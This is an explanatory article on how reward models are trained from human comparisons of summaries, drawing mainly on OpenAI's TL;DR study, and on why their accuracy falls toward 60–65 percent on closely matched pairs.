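# Reward model accuracy on close comparisons: why similar summaries are hard to rank and what accuracy near 65 percent implies

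## How a reward model learns from comparisons of summaries

A reward model is a language model that developers train to score text in place of a human judge. People compare two outputs for the same input and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model until its scores tend to favor the outputs they picked. Developers then use those scores to train a second language model, the policy, which writes the outputs. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) treats it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as one component of today's "post-training", alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

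People disagree most about which of two outputs is better when the two are about equally good, and reward models also do worst on such pairs. Much of the evidence comes from summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models at OpenAI on people's choices between short summaries of Reddit posts. On the closest pairs, people agreed with each other about 60 to 65 percent of the time, and the larger reward model's accuracy was in the same range. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models are small by present standards, but the task is simple enough to follow from start to finish, and OpenAI released the comparisons.

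### Posts, summaries and labelers

Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". An existing dataset contained about 3 million of these posts with their summaries. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow. Because length affects judgments of quality, they also kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). This left 123,169 posts, of which they set aside about 5 percent for validation. About two-thirds of the posts are about relationships. Summarization research more often used news articles, but on the standard news dataset the labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, which made the dataset a poor test of more sophisticated methods.

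The researchers started with GPT-3-style language models, at 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and trained them to imitate the TL;DRs. These supervised models wrote the first machine summaries and were the starting point for both the reward model and the policy.

About 80 contractors did the labeling, according to *learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's shorter account of the project. The researchers defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who will read only the summary. Before seeing the post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They then marked which summary they preferred, and how confidently, on a nine-point scale. The reward model's training used only their choices, not their confidence, and only one labeler judged most pairs.

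The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons. The team did not plan its make-up systematically, as they trained several generations of reward models and policies and took each batch of pairs from whichever policies seemed most useful at the time. By the paper's counts, about 44 percent of the comparisons pair a human-written summary with a machine-written one, and about 41 percent pair two summaries from the same policy. Many of the close pairs come from this second group.

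The public files contain more comparisons than the paper's figure suggests. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the pipeline with open models and trained their reward models on 92,858 comparisons from the released data. Two reward models described as "trained on TL;DR" may therefore have been trained on different data. They also counted 47 pairings of policies in the training portion and 241 in the validation portion, so validation includes many pairings that are absent from training.

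### From choices to scores

To make a reward model, the researchers took a supervised model and added a final layer that scores one summary of a post with a single number. The labelers chose between summaries but never scored them, so training has to infer the scores from their choices. This requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices.

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate chess players and sports teams from their results. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of each item is e raised to its score r, the formula becomes

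P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model predicts how often people will choose one summary over another by applying the logistic function to the difference between their scores. Suppose it gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.8. The difference is 0.4, e^−0.4 is about 0.67, and 1/(1 + 0.67) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 60 percent of the time.

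Training then compares this prediction with what the labeler did. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen summary preferred to rejected summary)

averaged over all the comparisons. If the labeler chose A, the loss on this pair is 0.51. If the labeler chose B, it is 0.91.

| Score difference | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring summary | Loss if the labeler agrees | Loss if the labeler disagrees |
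|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 0.62 | 65% | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Each comparison moves the scores a little. A choice of A widens the gap and a choice of B narrows it, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome. At a gap of 0.4, a choice of B therefore moves the scores one and a half times as far as a choice of A. If 60 of 100 people would choose A and 40 would choose B, the movements cancel at a gap of about 0.4, and there the scores settle. The model has then learned everything that the choices can teach about this pair, and 40 of the 100 choices still go against it. The reward for getting there is also slight: the average loss falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.67. (With one labeler per pair, no single pair shows a 60–40 split. The model has to pick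 up the proportion across many pairs that resemble one another.)

In the actual project, labelers edited summaries to improve them. One edit replaced "a guy" with "my ex" in a line about the person the writer was pining after. This raised the reward model's score by 0.69, which corresponds to a predicted preference of two to one for the edited summary. Summaries the researchers filtered out as too short or too long scored more than 0.5 lower on average than those they kept, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favor of the kept summaries.

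Bradley–Terry makes a fairly strong assumption about preferences. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, and the model then requires that they prefer A to C about 78 percent of the time. Real choices may not follow this rule. People might prefer A to B because A covers more, and B to C because B is more accurate, but split evenly between A and C. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in practice.

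### Why a score means nothing by itself

The formula contains only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. The added amount can also vary from post to post. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training policies without a separate reward model, proves in an appendix that two reward functions predict identical preferences if they differ only by a function of the input. They also lead to the same best policy under the penalized training described below.

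If a summary of a post about fleas scores 1.2 and a summary of a post about wedding dresses scores 0.8, that is no reason to think the first summary is better. No labeler compared the two, and the loss has no term relating their scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished reward models so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but this only sets the zero point by convention and doesn't make scores for different posts comparable.

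The size of the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary. Doubling every score would raise the earlier 60 percent prediction to 69 percent without changing the order of the summaries.

### Putting the score to use

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which requires no further training. The supervised model writes n summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. Stiennon and colleagues tried values of n up to 2,048.

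Reinforcement learning uses the same score to change the policy. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The project ran a million rounds, each with one post and one summary.

The policy does not receive the raw score, however. The researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

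reward = r(post, summary) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the supervised model)

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. In the main runs β was 0.05, and the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at a KL divergence of 14, so the penalty lowered the reward of an average summary by about 0.7 points. Best-of-n has a much smaller divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.2 for n = 512.

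The KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too weak, the scores keep rising while the summaries get worse, which is known as overoptimization.

### Accuracy, agreement and win rate

Three different percentages appear in this literature, often within a few lines of one another, and all come from people choosing between two outputs.

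A reward model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output that the person chose. Only the order of the scores counts, so scores of 1.2 and 0.8 earn the same credit as scores of 3 and −3. Accuracy measures agreement with people's choices, which is different from agreement with quality. In theoretical work, researchers can assume a true reward and count how often the learned reward orders pairs differently, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) does. Nobody has the true reward for a Reddit summary, so a labeler's choice is used in its place, including the labeler's mistakes and personal quirks.

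Agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two human labelers choose the same summary. Across the TL;DR training data, labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a person prefers one policy's summary of a post to another policy's summary of the same post. Human-written summaries can take the place of either policy's. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, up to a rescaling, win rate is the only measure of a policy that accounts for both what people prefer and how often the policy produces each output. They contrast it with ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, some of which the policy might rarely produce, and cite evidence that the two are only weakly correlated.

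A reward model's accuracy can differ from a policy's win rate. If a policy is compared with itself, its win rate is 50 percent by construction, however good or bad the reward model is. The reward model's accuracy on those same pairs could be 55 percent or 75 percent, depending on how well it can tell which sample is better. If a strong policy is compared with one that writes gibberish, the win rate approaches 100 percent, and so does the accuracy of almost any reward model, even one that can only detect gibberish.

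The TL;DR paper's best-known result is that people preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time. This figure is a win rate adjusted for length, and it does not measure how often the reward model predicts a labeler's choice. The policy had learned to write close to the maximum length, which labelers tended to like, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the identity of the two policies and the ratio of the two lengths, then set the lengths equal. By OpenAI's account, the adjustment lowered the win rate from 70 percent to 65. The win rate is easy to confuse with the reward model's accuracy on close pairs, which is near the same number by coincidence.

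Win rates also depend on who judges. Huang and colleagues report win rates against the same human-written summaries, but they used the language model GPT-3.5 as the judge, so their percentages are not directly comparable to OpenAI's.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy only on the reward model's scores, not directly on labelers' choices. As the policy improves, those scores increasingly have to separate one decent summary from another. If the reward model predicts only about 65 in 100 human choices between such summaries, when guessing would get 50, it is unclear how much the policy can learn from the scores.

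## What makes two summaries close

The quality of a summary can't be measured directly, so in practice a pair counts as close when people's votes on it split nearly evenly. Votes can split this way for at least four reasons. The difference in quality may be too small to notice. Each summary may be much better in one respect and much worse in another, so the differences roughly cancel. Labelers may care about different things. Some labelers may have rushed. The training data look the same in all four cases, but extra labels would help in only some of them.

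### Two pairs that split the vote

The appendix to the TL;DR paper by Stiennon and colleagues includes a post from a woman who is about to shop for wedding dresses. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears she will cry in the shop and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together. Summary A covers her doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, while Summary B covers only her fear of crying and giving offense. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

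The researchers considered A inaccurate because the post's writer never says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. They considered B accurate but too narrow to convey the post. They had told labelers to give the essence of a post more weight than accuracy, but also that there was no fixed rule for such trade-offs. Seven people had to decide whether A's inaccuracy or B's narrowness was worse.

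Seven votes are weak evidence of how labelers in general would split. If 70 percent of all labelers would choose A, a sample of seven would still come out 4 to 3 for A about 23 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent if all labelers were evenly split. The researchers also picked this pair out of ten contested ones because it illustrates the trade-off, so it shows that offsetting differences occur but not how often.

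*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes an example from the same data with more votes, in which two summaries received 11 each. In both, the writer asks whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the US or go somewhere new. One also includes a question about the best route, which makes it longer. On another pair, about someone dating a married man who still lives with his wife, the vote was 22 to 0. The winning summary includes the couple's separation and the disapproval of the writer's friends. The losing one omits the separation, and its sentence about the friends is hard to follow.

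Gooding and Mansoor attribute such contrasts to the "quality differential", or how far apart the two summaries are in quality. This fits the unanimous vote well, but the even vote is more ambiguous. All 22 labelers may have found the road-trip summaries about equal and picked almost at random, or 11 may have firmly preferred the shorter one while the other 11 wanted the question about the route included. We can't tell which happened from one vote per person.

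### What a second vote would reveal

Suppose every labeler is undecided about the road-trip pair and picks each summary half the time. A labeler who judges the pair twice will give the same answer 50 percent of the time. Now suppose half the labelers favor the shorter summary, half favor the longer one, and each picks their favorite 90 percent of the time. The overall vote is still even, and two labelers drawn at random still agree 50 percent of the time, but a labeler who judges the pair twice now gives the same answer 82 percent of the time.

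Carelessness affects votes differently, because guessing moves them closer to an even split on easy pairs as well as hard ones. But the split won't be close to even unless nearly everyone guesses. If half the labelers guess and the other half all see that A is better, A still gets about 75 percent of the votes. If a quarter of the labels on the married-man pair had been guesses, the chance of a 22 to 0 vote would have been only about one in twenty.

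| Cause of the split | Same person judges the pair again | More people judge the pair | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference too small to notice | Often switches | Vote stays near even, perhaps with a slight lead after many votes | Ratings of each separate quality are also nearly equal |
| Large differences that offset each other | May switch, as attention moves between qualities | Vote stays near even | Ratings of separate qualities differ widely |
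| People weigh qualities differently | Usually repeats the choice | Split persists | The same people side together on similar trade-offs |
| Careless or rushed labeling | Switches, even on easy pairs | A majority for the better summary emerges | Careful rereading settles the question |

Researchers rarely ask people to judge the same pair twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot answers written with and without stored facts about the user. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 cases (59 percent) when they had called it "slightly better". A change to "about the same" counted as a switch. Disagreement between people cannot explain the switches, because each person was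 compared only with themselves. With so few repeats, the gap between the two rates could be chance, but the researchers still thought the slight preferences too unreliable to use in testing their model.

Some raters are consistent in their own judgments but still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later, with the order reversed, no rating changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stable personal standards would produce this pattern, though these raters judged similarity, not quality.

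Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why labelers disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of chatbot responses in which at least three people had judged each pair. They read samples of the pairs on which labelers had taken opposite sides and sorted the causes into ten categories. The most common was the amount of detail, which played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Errors in the responses played a part in 14 and 24 percent of the samples, respectively; labelers can miss errors or differ in how much they mind them.

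They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than labeling mistakes. However, they had first removed the pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, and those pairs would include most of the differences too small to notice. Their result is therefore good evidence about why people disagree firmly, but weaker evidence about close pairs in general.

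Agreement also depends on how annotators do the task. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators used a new interface to pick the best of five summaries. Their average agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46, where 0 is chance, even though the summaries came from the same models. The annotators were new to the tool and had to rank several summaries instead of choosing one. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. It was also related to how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting it, so hesitation may be a sign of a hard comparison even when each person judges it only once.

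OpenAI researchers agreed with each other about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of this agreement probably came from researchers pointing out details that a colleague had missed. But a discussion can also settle which quality should count for more, so the high figure doesn't prove the original disagreements were mistakes.

### Similar wording, different quality

Two summaries can share nearly every word and still differ clearly in quality. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues then had other labelers choose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. The second group chose the edited version 85.6 percent of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave it the higher score 83.7 percent of the time. These figures come from the paper's appendix; those in the main text are slightly lower.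 One edit changed "loved" to "liked" in a line about what a girl had told the writer, and raised the model's score by 0.82. Another, to a summary about a tarantula and a smashed phone, lowered the score by 0.64.

The reward model and the labelers agreed on 76.7 percent of the pairs where the labeler was not uncertain. If their mistakes were independent, they would have agreed on about 74 percent. So although they preferred the edits at nearly the same rate, they often made mistakes on different ones.

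In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which keeps most of the words but makes the story false. The reward model scored the original higher 97.4 percent of the time. It scored a post's first three sentences higher in their proper order than shuffled only 75.5 percent of the time. In all these tests, someone had deliberately made one version better or worse, so the results do not predict accuracy on two ordinary samples. They do show that two summaries can share most of their words and still be easy to rank, so closeness cannot be defined as similar wording.

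Two texts can also differ a lot and still be close in quality. For the study of chatbot memory, the researchers used a language model to pick the 15 pairs per participant that differed most substantially, from a pool of 100. Of the pairs they judged, participants still called 18 percent "about the same". Similarity of wording is a tempting measure because it is easy to see. In the study of similarity ratings, raters' agreement about form was 0.61, nearly twice their agreement about meaning.

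### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out a theory of split votes in 1927, with examples such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* he started from the fact that one observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He inferred that a specimen does not make a fixed impression. Its apparent quality fluctuates around a most common value, which Thurstone took as its position S on the scale. The standard deviation of the fluctuation, σ, is the specimen's "discriminal dispersion", and it is larger for ambiguous specimens. On each occasion the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. This gives the law:

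S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the vote share converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so an even vote gives 0, 60 percent gives 0.25 and 65 percent gives 0.39. The correlation r measures how closely the two impressions rise and fall together. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions, which is the noise in the comparison.

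A vote is therefore close whenever the gap in quality is small relative to this noise. The gap may be tiny, as it seems to be for the road-trip pair, or the noise may be large. For the wedding-dress pair, a labeler's impression could vary widely depending on whether they first think of the invented doubts or the missing bridal party.

Pairs with different quality gaps can therefore get the same vote share. Another Thurstone paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example in which specimen B is one unit better than A, and C is one and a half units better than B. Impressions fluctuate more for B than for A, and most for C, so B gets 71 percent of the votes against A, and C gets 71 percent against B.

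The correlation may help explain why small edits are easy to judge. Suppose both dispersions are 1 and the gap is 0.4. If the impressions are independent, the better summary gets 61 percent of the votes. With a correlation of 0.9, it gets 81 percent, because most of what makes one summary look good or bad affects the other in the same way and cancels out. Two versions of a summary that differ by one word share almost everything except the edit. This extends Thurstone's argument, which was about separate pieces of handwriting, for which he expected the correlation to be near zero.

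In the simplest version of the law, all dispersions are equal and the correlation is zero, so the gap is 1.41 times x₁₂. This version is almost the same as the Bradley–Terry model used to train reward models, but it uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Thurstone thought the simplest version suitable for "rather coarse scaling".

Thurstone wrote that his law of comparative judgment can treat a group's votes like one person's repeated judgments unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Labelers are split this way if some firmly prefer short summaries and others firmly prefer long ones. *Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that when a quality has no outside measure, a 60 percent vote means that 60 percent of the judgments were alike, not that 60 percent were correct.

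### Luce and the cups of coffee

In Thurstone's theory, even the smallest difference makes one option slightly more likely to be chosen. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) allows for differences too small to produce a preference. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is offered 401 cups that range from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. They are indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefer the first to the last.

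Indifference is therefore not transitive: a person can be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, and still prefer A to C. Luce called an ordering of this kind a semiorder. A theorem by Scott and Suppes, which Suzuki restates, gives it a simple form for any finite set of options. Each option has a utility u, and the person prefers A to B exactly when

u(A) > u(B) + δ

where δ is the smallest difference that the person can notice. The same could happen with a summary that someone rewrites one word at a time. A labeler might call each version equal to the last and still prefer the first to the final one. It would be a mistake to conclude from the string of ties that all the versions deserve the same score.

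The two theories also differ on whether enough votes will always show which summary is better. Under Thurstone's law, they will. Under the threshold theory, labelers who have to choose can only guess when the difference is below everyone's threshold, so more votes won't help. It would be hard to tell which theory is right about a particular pair of summaries, because distinguishing a true share of 52 percent from an even split takes about 2,500 votes.

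People also differ in how often they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared items for aesthetic quality, and the share of comparisons each expert called a tie ranged from zero to 25.7 percent. Those who called fewer ties may have noticed finer differences, or they may have been less willing to leave a comparison undecided.

### What a single score leaves out

A Bradley–Terry reward model predicts votes only from the gap between two scores. If it were fitted to the votes alone, the gap would be about 0.3 for the wedding-dress pair and 0 for the road-trip pair. These gaps don't show that the wedding-dress summaries have large offsetting defects while the road-trip summaries say nearly the same thing. By Thurstone's formula, a small correction to one road-trip summary could make most labelers prefer it, but the same gain in quality would shift the wedding-dress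 vote much less because that comparison is noisier.

A single score also can't show how labelers' preferences differ. *Comparisons vs. Preferences*, a short note on measurement, uses coffee as an example. Tasters should mostly agree on which of two cups is sweeter, but which cup they prefer depends on how sweet each of them likes it. Similarly, everyone can see which road-trip summary is longer, but if half the labelers prefer the longer one and half prefer the shorter one, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is zero, the same as if nobody cared about length.

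Scores also cannot represent a cycle of preferences. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes an annotator who ranks one sentence above a second, and the second above a third, because of their grammar, but ranks the third above the first because it is more fluent. No three scores can reproduce these preferences. The paper proposes counting such cycles as a check on annotators that takes less work than having them judge the same items twice. But an annotator who changes criteria between pairs may have a good reason for each choice, so a cycle does not prove carelessness.

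Reward models often don't give two responses nearly equal scores even when they should. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models left about as wide a gap between the scores when labelers disagreed about which response was better as when they agreed. This was true even when the researchers trained the models on every individual label instead of the majority's choice.

### Why two samples from one policy tend to be close

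When two summaries come from different policies, one policy may be better on average, and votes over many posts will tend to favor it. But the result for a single post can still depend on which summaries the policies produced. *Compare without Despair* (2024) therefore has raters compare several sampled pairs for the same input, and treats a rater as inconsistent if they prefer each model at least once. Two summaries from the same policy have no such average difference, so one can be better than the other only because individual samples vary.

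Training with a reward model probably reduces this variation in quality, because it makes low-scoring summaries less likely. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7, and 45 percent of the trained policy's summaries got a 7 for overall quality, compared with 20 percent of the supervised model's. If the ratings of two summaries of the same post were independent, both would get a 7 in about 20 percent of pairs from the trained policy and 4 percent from the supervised model. These estimates are rough because the rated summaries were each model's most predictable output, while researchers collecting pairs sample more randomly to get two different texts.

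Two samples from the same policy also tend to run close to the maximum length, so length is less help in choosing between them, and both may make the same mistake. The paper's appendix shows a randomly chosen pair from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, summarizing a post about flea treatments. The post's writer says that one product, Comfortis, works but might harm the dogs. One summary lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are learning to resist, and the other says that nothing has worked. Both get the central fact wrong, so labelers must choose based on smaller differences in phrasing and emphasis. Pairs of varied samples from a single trained policy were the hardest in the project, and OpenAI's own researchers agreed on only about 65 percent of them.

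## How accuracy falls as pairs get closer

OpenAI's researchers agreed less often on which of two summaries was better when the summaries came from more similar sources. Two researchers made the same choice about 80 percent of the time when one summary was a sample from a supervised model and the other was human-written. They agreed 73 percent of the time on two samples from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, and 65 percent of the time on two samples from a single trained policy. The 73 percent figure has a standard error of 4 points, so the true rate is probably within about 8 points of it. Stiennon and colleagues give no standard errors for the other two figures.

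The agreement rates leave out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which probably include many of the closest pairs. Rates for labelers ranged more widely, from about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest, so closeness explains only part of that range.

### Two samples from the same model

Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs of summaries of the same text, both written by the same model at the same temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks less probable words. The pairs came from three models that summarize Reddit posts and one that summarizes news articles. They counted how often a second labeler, a reward model or a simple rule picked the summary a labeler had preferred.

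| Percent matching the labeler (± one standard error) | 1.3B supervised model | 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B trained policy | News model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 66.9 ± 4.3 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8 ± 2.0 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 | 64.8 ± 1.4 |
| Longer summary | 54.4 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 55.8 ± 2.2 | 62.4 ± 1.4 |
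| More copying from the text | 58.0 ± 1.2 | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 52.7 ± 2.1 | 49.6 ± 1.4 |
| Higher ROUGE | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 55.2 ± 1.4 |
| More probable under the 6.7B supervised model | 61.9 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 47.3 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 1.4 |

The larger reward model was correct about 70 percent of the time on samples from either supervised model, but only 62.3 percent on the trained policy's samples. This drop is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reward model's margin over guessing shrank by more than a third.

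Labelers' agreement with each other fell even more, from 70.8 to 60.4 percent, but the evidence for this drop is much weaker. Few posts had more than one label, and the standard error of 5.9 points on the lower figure implies about 70 comparisons. The true rate could be between about 49 and 72 percent, so labelers may have agreed as often on the trained policy's samples as on the supervised model's. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of pairs from the trained policy, which is better evidence that people find these pairs harder.

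The reward model did as well as a second labeler on every source, within the error. It may still have had room to improve, because a model that predicts the majority's choice can match one labeler more often than another labeler does. The result also depends on whose choices count as correct. On the 1.3B supervised model's samples, the larger reward model matched researchers 78.0 percent of the time (± 3.9), compared with 70.8 percent for labelers.

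Closeness may not be the only reason for the drop. About 8,700 of the reward model's training pairs, roughly 13 percent, compared two samples from the same trained policy, but those policies were all smaller and had been trained with earlier reward models. The training data had no samples from the final 6.7B policy, because OpenAI trained that policy later, using this reward model's scores. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from summaries that were unfamiliar to the reward model. Labelers don't have this problem, so a precise measurement of their agreement would have helped separate the two explanations.

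The two reward models, which learned from the same comparisons and differ mainly in size, also disagreed with each other more often on the trained policy's samples. They picked the same summary 71.4 percent of the time on those samples, compared with 78.8 percent on samples from either supervised model. Inconsistent labeling of the test pairs cannot explain the drop, because this comparison uses no human labels.

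### Length and other simple rules

Always picking the longer summary, a rule that ignores meaning, gives a baseline for interpreting low accuracy. On Reddit posts, this rule agreed with labelers between 54 and 57 percent of the time, and did about as well on the trained policy's samples as on the others. As the reward model's accuracy fell, its lead over the rule shrank from 16.4 points on the 1.3B supervised model's samples to 6.5 on the trained policy's. The smaller reward model led by only 1.6 points on those samples, which is within the error.

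On news articles, choosing the longer summary matched the labeler's choice 62.4 percent of the time, while the larger reward model matched it 66.5 percent of the time. (The paper's main text gives 62.4 percent as the smaller reward model's accuracy on news, but the appendix gives that figure for length and 64.8 percent for the smaller model, so the main text probably has the wrong number.) One might naturally conclude that the reward model, which had never trained on news, was mostly measuring length.

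The appendix has enough data to test this. On the news pairs, the reward model picked the longer summary 64.7 percent of the time. If a taste for length were all it had in common with labelers, the two would agree whenever both picked the longer summary or both picked the shorter one:

0.647 × 0.624 + 0.353 × 0.376 ≈ 0.54

The reward model and the length rule actually agreed 66.5 percent of the time. For the trained policy's Reddit summaries, the same calculation predicts 51 percent agreement, and the actual figure is 62.3 percent. So length alone explains little of the reward model's success, even where the length rule is nearly as accurate, because the two are often right about different pairs.

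However, the reward model favors length more than people do. In the test where labelers edited summaries to improve them, the larger model preferred 89.2 percent of the edits that made a summary longer, and other labelers preferred 88.6 percent. When the edits made a summary shorter, the model preferred 66.0 percent of them, compared with 76.2 percent for the labelers.

ROUGE, a standard measure of summary quality, counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Its rankings matched the labelers' about 57 percent of the time on samples from the supervised models and 49.9 percent of the time on samples from the trained policy, which is no better than chance. This is likely because word overlap can reveal when a summary misses the subject of the post, but training had made such summaries rare.

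Choosing the summary with the higher probability under the supervised model did even worse, with accuracy falling from 61.9 to 47.3 percent. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it tends to shrink as the text gets longer. The more probable summary was the longer one in only about 30 percent of the trained policy's pairs. Labelers slightly preferred longer summaries, which would help explain why this rule's accuracy fell below 50 percent.

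Stiennon and colleagues also compared each rule with the majority vote of at least three labelers. On the trained policy's samples, length matched the majority 80 percent of the time and the larger reward model 75 percent. This gap is no reason to prefer length to the reward model, because the errors are 9 to 10 points. Every figure involving an automatic rule in the row for these samples is a multiple of five, which suggests that only about 20 pairs had enough votes.

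Reward models can also do badly on pairs that are not close. When one summary was a post's title and the other was the same title repeated twice, the 6.7B reward model scored the single title higher only 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for the 1.3B model. Few people would hesitate over this choice, so accuracy near 60 percent doesn't by itself show that the pairs are close.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

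Taking both outputs from one model makes close pairs more common, but some will still be easy to rank. A more direct method is to ask people how much better their choice is. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, did this on a large scale at Meta while building a family of chat models. Each annotator wrote a prompt and read two answers from different versions of the model, at varying temperatures. The annotator then chose one and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

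Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, some about helpfulness and some about safety, and trained a separate reward model for each purpose. The team set aside 1,000 examples from every batch of annotations for testing.

| Reward model, on its own test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
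| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

Both reward models became less accurate with each step toward closer pairs. Their margin over chance shrank by roughly 40 percent at each of the first two steps and by about 60 percent at the last, leaving little of it. The helpfulness model's 60.9 percent on "slightly better" pairs is close to the 62.3 percent that OpenAI's model scored on summaries from its trained policy, although the tasks are very different.

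Touvron and colleagues give no standard errors. If the weakest category contained 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and 54.7 percent would be about three standard errors above chance. The reward model would then have learned something about these pairs, but very little. Many of the labels in this category are also little better than guesses, because annotators had to choose even when they were unsure.

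The strength of a preference is one person's opinion and does not show how other people would vote. Zhang and colleagues found in other chatbot data that two annotators can each think a different answer is significantly better. Still, Touvron and colleagues report that annotators agreed more on pairs with distinct answers, so a weak preference seems to go with a closer vote on average.

A reward model trained for safety also lost accuracy on helpfulness pairs as preferences weakened, but it started much lower. It scored 64.6 percent on pairs where one answer was significantly better, 16 points below the helpfulness model. On pairs with the weakest preferences, it scored 52.2 percent, only 2.5 points below the helpfulness model. Close pairs are therefore a poor test of which reward model is better, because even a large difference between models produces only a small difference in accuracy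 on them.

### The average depends on the mix of pairs

The helpfulness model's overall accuracy of 63.2 percent depends on how many pairs of each kind happened to be in the test set. Suppose a test set contained only pairs from the strongest and weakest categories. The model's accuracy would be

80.7 × (share of clear pairs) + 54.7 × (share of near-even pairs)

Average accuracy comes to 59.9 percent when 20 percent of the pairs are clear, 67.7 percent when 50 percent are, and 75.5 percent when 80 percent are. The reward model is the same in all three cases, but someone who saw only the averages might mistake the change in the test for a major improvement in the model.

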